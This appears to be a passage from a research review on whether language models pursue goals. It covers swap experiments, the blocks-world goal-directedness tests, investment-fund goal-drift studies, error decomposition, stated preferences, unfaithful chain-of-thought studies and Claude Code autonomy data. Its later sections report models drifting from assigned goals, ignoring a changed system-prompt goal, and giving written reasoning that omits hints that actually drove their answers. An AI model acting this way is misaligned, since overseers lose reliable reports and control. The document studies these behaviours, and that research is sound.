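Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. If they make its position independent of its choice, it has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese. From these results, the procedure labels *D* as a decision and *U* as the goal of that decision.

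The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same situation many times and letting it adapt from one trial to the next. A change that lasts only one trial doesn't count, because even a very clever mouse couldn't know about it.

The procedure provably recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that agents always choose the best available action and that experimenters can set every mechanism however they like. Nobody can experiment this freely on a working company, but software simulations come much closer to allowing it.

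### The thermostat and the rewired heater

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat still switches the heater on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

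This result differs from Dung's, because he attributes minimal goal-directedness to a thermostat for restoring the temperature after a draught. A fixed rule is enough for that, since a draught changes the temperature of the room. The rewiring changes what the thermostat's signal does, so only something that can change the rule can deal with it.

The thermostat fits the tool-user claim well. It keeps following its rule, and a person notices that the room is freezing and corrects the problem, so a person with the system can do better than the system alone. If the system makes the correction itself, the person loses that advantage. Whether a system adapts therefore matters for competition, even if we don't call it an agent.

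Systems also adapt at different speeds. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when cold with a species that may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They suggest measuring both how quickly a system adapts and how well it performs afterwards.

### Frozen models, feedback and training

A language model can also adapt at different speeds, so the test can give different results for the same model. Suppose a language-model agent keeps an office at 20 degrees with two commands, "heat" and "cool", and an electrician swaps the wires for the two commands.

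If the model receives a single temperature reading and issues one command, it will output "heat" in a cold room even if the wiring has been reversed so that this command cools the room. Its parameters are fixed, and its input text doesn't mention the change. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, such a program no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, so it generally isn't an agent by their definition.

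The answer may change if the software adds each new reading to the text. The model then processes a record in which the temperature was 17 degrees, the model output "heat", and the temperature fell to 16. If it then outputs "cool", it has adapted without any change to its parameters. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this contextual adaptation. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and require an agent to act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They rate a thermostat as having no adaptation and a language model as having contextual adaptation. However, they think a language model represents only correlations between prompts and responses, while a self-driving car represents what its steering and braking will do. They argue for these ratings but did not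 test them with a swap experiment.

Training is the slowest of the three. If the developers kept training the model with the wires swapped and rewarded it for a comfortable office, it could learn to output "cool" in a cold room, which is why Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent.

Even the training process adapts only under certain conditions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments with small language models in a puzzle environment where the right decision was sometimes to switch to a new action. Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch only if they already tried the new action often enough to be rewarded for it. When they tried it rarely, close to that threshold, a training run taught them to switch for every rule or for none. If the office model never outputs "cool" in a cold room, the training program has no success to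 reward.

What a model has already learned may matter too. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a swap in training. The experimenters first rewarded a model for one sequence of two answers, then trained copies of it towards the same sequence, the reverse sequence or a repeated answer. They also swapped the words that stood for the answers, to rule out a preference for a particular word. The model's later learning was affected by how rewards had depended on its earlier actions.

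Restarting a system can show whether it adapted through text or through its parameters. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the office agent goes back to "heat" in a cold room, it had adapted only through the record of readings, but if it still outputs "cool", its parameters changed. They count a memory file the system writes for itself as text, so the restart has to exclude it. They also recommend comparing the system with an identical copy that did not have the same experience, and repeating the runs because outputs vary at random.

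An employer who buys the office agent gets the model, its software and its record of readings. The training process usually stays with the developer, and a new version may take months to arrive. If the agent adapts only through training, someone in the office still has to notice and correct the cold in the meantime.

### Swapping the effects of two actions

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on people and language models. In each trial, the participant saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and chose left or right. The correct choice paid $25 or $5, and the wrong one paid nothing. After a while, the experimenters swapped the correct choice for all four words without warning. The models received a written record of earlier words, choices and payments, but their parameters did not change,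 so the experiment tested whether they could adapt to feedback during a task.

The choice after the first mistake is the most informative. A participant that had only memorised the right answer for each word would have to relearn all four. One that worked out that all the answers had reversed would also change its answer to the next word, before getting any feedback on that word under the new rule.

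Zeng and Wang found both patterns in people and in language models. In the sessions with quick adaptation, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on the first trial after the swap, then rose on the next trial to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. In the remaining sessions, accuracy recovered slowly, as if the participant were relearning the words one at a time.

These percentages make the models look better than they were. The researchers selected the quick sessions by checking whether accuracy was above chance on the trial after the first mistake, so high accuracy on that trial partly results from the selection. The share of sessions with quick adaptation is a better measure, and it was significantly lower for models than for people. Proprietary models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally had a higher share than open-weight models. Among the open-weight models, the share rose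 with size. Companies have since released newer models, so the gap with people may have changed.

Zeng and Wang also examined the public models' internal states. In the quick sessions, these states represented the current rule more separately from the word on display. When the researchers trained the upper layers to separate the two more clearly, quick sessions became 2.7 times as common. This suggests that keeping track of the rule helped the models adapt.

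Other experiments show less flexibility. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports that Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices, responded only weakly when the rewarded option changed, and in some runs not at all, even though its training data included a similar task with reversals.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports how often models changed their choice after a loss in a game with one better option. With settings that strongly favoured the most probable token, Gemini 2.5 switched after 1% of losses, DeepSeek after 2% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. Ignoring a single loss usually made sense because the models were choosing the better option at least 95% of the time. With settings that allowed much more randomness, Gemini switched after 51% of losses but chose the better option only 65% of the time, so switching more often does not necessarily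 mean that a model is adapting well.

A language model could also behave like a person in such experiments because its training text describes the experiments. Schulz and Scheuber raise this problem for studies that attribute psychiatric conditions to models, and it applies here too. Nonsense words make it harder for a model to rely on remembered answers, but they don't hide the general pattern of a rule that reverses. If someone wants to know whether the model can replace a worker, the source of its behavior matters only if the model fails to adapt in unfamiliar situations.

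### Boundaries and variables

The results of these tests depend on choices that the tests themselves do not settle. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that each depends on the frame:

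- **Individuality.** An observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether something causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal graph.
- **Goals.** Every system acts as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing exactly that, so the observer needs a principle for excluding trivial goals.
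- **Adaptation.** An observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count. A rule that always gives the same output for the same input is fixed in one sense, but its output still varies with the input.

The last condition explains why the office agent is hard to classify. If its input is the entire record of readings and commands, the model is a fixed function from records to commands, which the rewiring did not change. If its input is only the current temperature, the agent has adapted, because it used to issue "heat" at 17 degrees and now issues "cool". Both descriptions are correct. The settings that made Gemini switch more often raise a similar question about individuality, because they belong to the software that selects tokens, not to the model's parameters.

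Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels their procedure assigns depend on which variables the observer includes in the graph. In their example, the variables are the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, it labels the thermometer as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the observer leaves out the readings instead, it labels the thermometer as the goal.

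Their procedure can also fail when agents work together. In one of their examples, a robot helps a person and shares the person's goal, but it can learn what the person prefers only by watching what the person does. The procedure wrongly assigns all of the robot's and the person's decisions to a single agent. This seriously limits its use for studying a person working with AI, because the two usually work towards the same result and the question is what each contributes.

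Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say a formal proof is still to come. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which is too strong in practice. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but a passenger who wants to know when it will arrive can easily choose between them. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its heating still needs a caretaker should test the whole system it would buy, including the readings and any memory file, for as long as it could tolerate a cold office. A researcher studying where a model's goals come from should include its training.

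### Adaptation to someone else's goal

Even with a sensible frame, passing the test does not show that a system has goals of its own. The office agent adapts to the rewiring to reach a temperature that people chose. Miehling and colleagues say their version of the definition concerns autonomy in means, not ends, so a system can satisfy it by finding new ways to reach an assigned goal. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept every result from a swap experiment and still deny that anything is at stake for the model.

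A test with a single swap is also easy to pass. An engineer could add a rule that reverses the thermostat's signal whenever the room gets colder with the heater on. The thermostat would then handle the rewired heater, but it would be no better at handling an open window or a broken sensor. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many kinds of change a system adapts to, and whether it adapts when someone gives it a different goal.

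Researchers can also keep the task the same and change what depends on success. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven language models this way, on tasks such as writing an essay or a grant proposal abstract. Each task was given in two prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, for example which country's citizens it would save. Judges who did not know about these consequences compared the results to see whether the model had done better work for the outcome it valued more. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour, which is a reason not to treat the preferences a model expresses as the goals that drive its work.

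An employer has more reason to care how well the system adapts than whether it passes the test. If the office agent takes ten cold mornings to discover that the wires have changed, it passes, but a caretaker who would have noticed on the first morning is still worth employing.

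## Experiments on goal pursuit in language models

An AI agent that takes ten cold mornings to correct an office's heating may be unable to do it sooner, or it may have the ability and fail to use it. Only unused ability is evidence against goal pursuit. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by comparing what a language model does with what it could do, and by searching its internal activity for maps and plans.

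### Separating ability from goal pursuit

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measured it in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block repeatedly, but each reading contained a random error of around 10%. A sensible approach would be to measure every block several times, average the readings for each and stack the two tallest.

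To find out how well a model could have done, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they added errors from that record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate task. Its score is

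(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model used all its ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In a hypothetical example, towers built from randomly chosen pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres. A skilled model could reach 17 but reaches only 16.5, so it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model could reach at most 16 and does so, which gives it a score of 1. The clumsy model scores higher because it makes full use of its ability. Ranking by task success alone would put the skilled model first, since task success depends on both ability and how fully a model uses it.

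Three further tasks used the same method. In one, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible, which requires thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best. In another, it also had to build the towers move by move. The software had a 20% chance of replacing each move with a random one and a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. In the last task, the model did not know the heights, so it had to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

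Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The usual failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included the remark that it should probably take multiple measurements, but the model measured each block only once and built a poor tower.

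The results also show that a model can score high without fully succeeding at the task. No model built the two equal towers perfectly when moves could go wrong, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well as they had in the separate building task. GPT-4o was almost perfect in the separate building task but did no better than the other models on the larger task, so its score was lower.

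The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on another test, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or stop. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Prompts had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it near full use of its ability.

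The method assumes that a model shows its full ability on a short task, and it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its output short, that training discourages repeated measuring, so a low score may reflect a competing aim rather than a lack of aims. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer, because these models kept inventing the results of their own measurements. Developers now build most language-model agents on reasoning models, so the scores come from an older kind of system.

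Unused ability supports the tool-user claim, at least at first. A person could improve the tower by telling the model to measure again, even if they can't measure blocks any better than it can, so the two together would do better than the model alone. But a developer could build that instruction into the software once, and the person would then have nothing to add.

### A model's map of its surroundings

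A system can also fail at a goal it is pursuing because its information is wrong, like someone who runs to the wrong platform while trying to catch a train. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by combining tests of behaviour with probes. A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact, such as where a goal is, from the numbers inside a model while it runs. If the probe predicts well on new examples, those numbers contain information about that fact.

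GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal cell in a square grid between 7 and 15 cells wide. At each step, it received the whole grid as text and chose to go up, down, left or right. Some grids were completely open, and others were mazes with only one route. The researchers compared each move with the best possible one.

The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that its moves depended on the layout of the task and not on a bias such as favouring one side.

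The researchers also tested the model on grids containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a useless key on one route and in 75.5% with no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

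The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, correctly labelling about 70% of cells as open, a wall, the goal or the model's own position. They usually located the goal and the model approximately, with an average error of less than two cells even on the largest grids, but they often missed walls. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the model's internal numbers, labelled only 39.1% of cells correctly on grids 11 cells wide, the size on which the better probe did best.

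Other probes were used to predict the model's planned moves from its activity. The best of them predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity just before the written reasoning began and 66.5% of the time from activity just after it ended, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe correctly predicted five moves in a row in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The model's activity seems to shift from representing the general layout to representing the immediate move as it reasons.

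Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model. They conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, two of the four possible moves often shorten the route, so some of these matches would occur by chance.

The model's moves also fit the decoded map less well than this explanation predicts. About 87% of the moves were right on the real grid, but only 82.5% were right on the decoded map. If the map had captured everything the model used, it should have explained the moves at least as well as the real grid did. The researchers attribute the gap to choosing a single most likely cell for the goal and another for the model. When they allowed several likely cells, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did, but allowing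 more cells also makes a match easier.

A map that a probe can read may not influence the model's moves. To test whether it does, the researchers moved the goal or starting point, ran the model on the changed grid, and copied its internal activity into the original run. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all its layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect on its choices. Davidson held that a reason must cause the action it explains, and it remains unproven that this model's map causes its moves.

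### Keeping to a goal

Most jobs take longer than crossing a grid, and a model can drift from its goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift by having models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received emails from staff and news about rival funds, which put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. A model that invested 80% of its money in suitable companies without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

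All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Messages were most effective when they appealed to aims from the models' training. For example, an email about how a pension fund would benefit worked better than a blunt demand. As with the useless key, the assigned goal seems to have competed with something the model had learned earlier.

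In another version, the model had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to reducing emissions, then switch back to reducing emissions directly. This was harder for the models than steady pressure, and drift increased with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 such runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

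Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the stronger drift after a change of plan. The first was that models lose track of distant instructions, in which case any long text should have the same effect. Most of the drift disappeared, however, when the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The second was that models continue the pattern in the record of their earlier responses. When the researchers replaced those responses with nonsense sentences, drift rose with the number of examples. This seems to support the second explanation, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The third was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the original goal while they pursue the temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more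 when it continued one from GPT-4o mini. These differences were usually not statistically significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal. Several models continued in the wrong direction. Others seemed to identify the right goal but did not fully return to it; for instance, they invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

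Persistence can also be a fault, as when a model fails to respond to a new instruction because of its own past behaviour. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched when it could reason at length first.

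The emergency-room version of the experiment shows that drift is not always bad. The model's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure came from hospital messages and the deaths of critically ill patients. A model that began to treat the sickest patients first would receive a high drift score, though most people would approve of the change. The score measures how closely a model follows its assigned goal, so it does not distinguish a lapse from a refusal for a good reason.

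Inherited drift matters at work because agents often take over tasks that another system or person began. A new fund manager who found coal shares in a low-emission fund would probably check the client's instructions. A model that copies its predecessor's mistakes needs someone else to check them, though this was largely no longer necessary for GPT-5.1 in this simulation.

### Consistent and scattered errors

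When a model does fail, its errors may point the same way each time or in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, treat this as a clue to whether it was pursuing a wrong goal or no stable goal. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The following made-up example shows the calculation for a question whose correct answer is 10.

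| Answers in four attempts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software, where each attempted repair passed or failed a set of tests. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models in the Qwen3 family.

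The share of error from variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had more scattered errors than shorter ones, but similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered. The paper predicts that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

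Critics objected to both the measure and the prediction. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors are almost entirely "incoherent", but it makes so few that it could pursue a dangerous goal very effectively. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of the comparison within questions, which is that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look justified than a short one. If so, the scatter comes partly from the questions, and the result is weaker evidence about the models.

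Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the measure concerns the error that remains when a model falls short. If most of that error is variance, any unintended goal is less likely to stay the same across runs. He also apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. In the discussion under RobertM's post, the team also conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because it can also mean how few errors a model makes or how well its errors agree within one attempt.

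The result is fairly good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about hidden aims, because the tasks had correct answers and the researchers saw no serious mismatch between what developers had rewarded and what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect bias, or consistent error, to become more important as models improve if there is such a mismatch. A model would show this kind of error if it gamed its software tests the same way every time or concealed a goal.

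Scattered errors are also easier to correct without a person. In one experiment, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. A company could therefore run an invoice through a model five times and take the most common answer. Repetition won't undo a payment that the agent has already sent, or reveal an error that occurs every time. People are most useful in those cases, if they can recognise the error.

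### Stated preferences and the quality of work

Some researchers think that models have acquired aims that nobody assigned. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes, labelled "A" and "B", from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices.

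In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average value *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a spread *σ<sub>x</sub>*. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*Φ*((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)),

where *Φ* converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outcomes with the same average value give 0.5. If the difference is 1 and the square root is also 1, the probability is 0.84.

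Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of options formed a cycle, such as choosing a parrot over a cat, a cat over a dog and a dog over a parrot. Mazeika and colleagues also report some troubling rankings, including cases where a model valued AIs above humans. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

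Later models have shown the same consistency, but the conclusion has held up less well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the choice experiment on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Judges then compared the work each model did on four writing tasks for an outcome from the top third of its ranking with the work it did for one from the bottom third. The study also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference.

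| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often judges chose its work |
|---|---|---|
| Success brings a highly ranked outcome | Success brings a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do well | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class" | The prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No stated consequence | 40.5% |

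A result of 50% means no difference, and the 51.2% for highly ranked outcomes is statistically indistinguishable from that. A simple appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better, but their own rankings didn't have that effect. The harmful causes are a partial exception, in that they show consequences can affect a model's work. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this may be another effect of training rather than of the model's own ranking.

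Models' judgements of value may be inconsistent even when the models only have to state them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. If the person would pay £200 for a bicycle and £50 for a lamp, then £150 should make up for getting the lamp instead of the bicycle. The models' answers did not fit any single set of values. This result does not refute Mazeika and colleagues, because the judgements concern somebody else's preferences and require exact amounts as well as a ranking. It is still a problem for a company whose shopping agent relies on such estimates.

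Shea argued that an agent's goals must work together over time. A consistent ranking meets part of that requirement, but if it doesn't affect the work it is supposed to motivate, it resembles an opinion more than a goal. A person can also sincerely say they value fitness and never exercise, but we at least have other evidence that people have desires.

### Planned words and stated reasons

The clearest evidence that a language model uses a plan comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it produced the first word of that line.

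The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" but no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore helped cause the words before it. Arghal and colleagues could not obtain this kind of causal evidence for their maps, but they cite the study as one of several in which models selected later output before producing what came in between.

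This result complicates Butlin's argument that training on text cannot teach a model to produce one word for the sake of a later one. Human poets choose their rhymes in advance, so a model that predicts verse well may learn to do something similar by imitation. Butlin could still say that the model is copying the results of other people's planning and does not value the rhyme as a result of its own action. It is therefore arguable whether the model meets Dung's definition of planning, which requires a system to have learned the value of steps for what they make possible. The plan also covered only a single line, while a job may require planning months ahead.

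A language model's stated reasons for an answer can be unreliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions too, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. That reasoning was at best a partial explanation, since the pattern had helped cause the answer.

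Another way to test whether a model uses its stated reasoning is to alter the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. The model was using the text if its answer changed, but may not have been if the answer stayed the same. The results varied greatly between tasks, so how much a model relies on its stated reasoning depends on the task.

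Reasoning models do somewhat better, but not well enough for anyone to take their explanations at face value. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages could be quite different for current ones.

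Arike and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring what models bought. They also asked each model to state its goal at the end, and here the statements matched the behaviour fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named the wrong one in a large majority of runs. A model's account of its goal can be informative, but someone has to check it against behaviour first.

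People also sometimes invent reasons after making a decision, so unfaithful explanations don't by themselves show that a system never acts for reasons. But they make supervision harder, because a manager who approves a loan after reading a model's explanation may be checking reasons that didn't affect the recommendation.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported conversations with them. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, which some people took as a new name for the animal. Sceptics pointed out that she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely repeating signs his teachers had just made.

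Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that AI researchers risk repeating these mistakes. They criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They argue that this research attributes human traits too readily, relies on anecdotes, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also want more control conditions, which show what a system does when the supposed motive is absent.

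None of the experiments above set out to catch a model scheming, but the criticism applies to some of them, most strongly to the claim that models have values. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' answers to a questionnaire were consistent and described the result in terms of values, without first showing that the rankings guided the models' other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* added the missing controls, and the effect of the supposed motive disappeared.

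The experiments with blocks and grids are less open to this objection. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring again is an anecdote, but counts of measurements across many runs support the same point. Everitt and colleagues also start from a definition that allows a model to fail. Their language is looser. They ask whether models "slack off", which suggests laziness where there may only be a trained tendency towards short output. Arghal and colleagues similarly call their decoded maps "beliefs". Taking these words literally assumes an answer to the question the experiments are meant to investigate.

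Of these experiments, the goal-drift research has the strongest methods. Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline, tested rival explanations, and said they were describing the models' behaviour, not what went on inside them. The rhyme experiment was also controlled, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the model then wrote a different line.

Nearly all this work lacks a control group of people doing the same tasks. Everitt and colleagues compare each model with its own best performance, and Arghal and colleagues use a perfect route-finder for comparison. Many people would probably measure each block once and start building, and some fund managers would give in to a persuasive email. Until someone tests people on these tasks, we can't conclude from a model's lapses that it pursues goals less steadily than the person whose job it might take.

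## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Outside experiments, users rather than researchers decide how much a language model is allowed to do, and companies that sell AI agents keep records of those decisions. The records show in detail how people supervise agents, but rarely whether the supervision improves the work.

### How much people hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's language-model agent for programming, and on a sample of nearly a million single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic counted any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent, so the study describes how people use such systems and does not address the philosophical question of whether they are really agents.

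The researchers timed each turn, from when Claude Code started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious projects. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn.

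Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and watching for trouble. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction regardless of the user's experience.

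The reasons for stopping reveal more about what people add. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for a password or other access.

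Some of these contributions are likely to last longer than others. A correction shows that the person knew something the system had missed. A choice between approaches may depend on what the user wants, which only the user can decide. But a person who types in a password only gives permission, which an employer could grant once, in advance.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if *A*, the value of what the system produces alone, was rising. It doesn't show that the remaining interventions were unnecessary, since nobody ran the same sessions without them.

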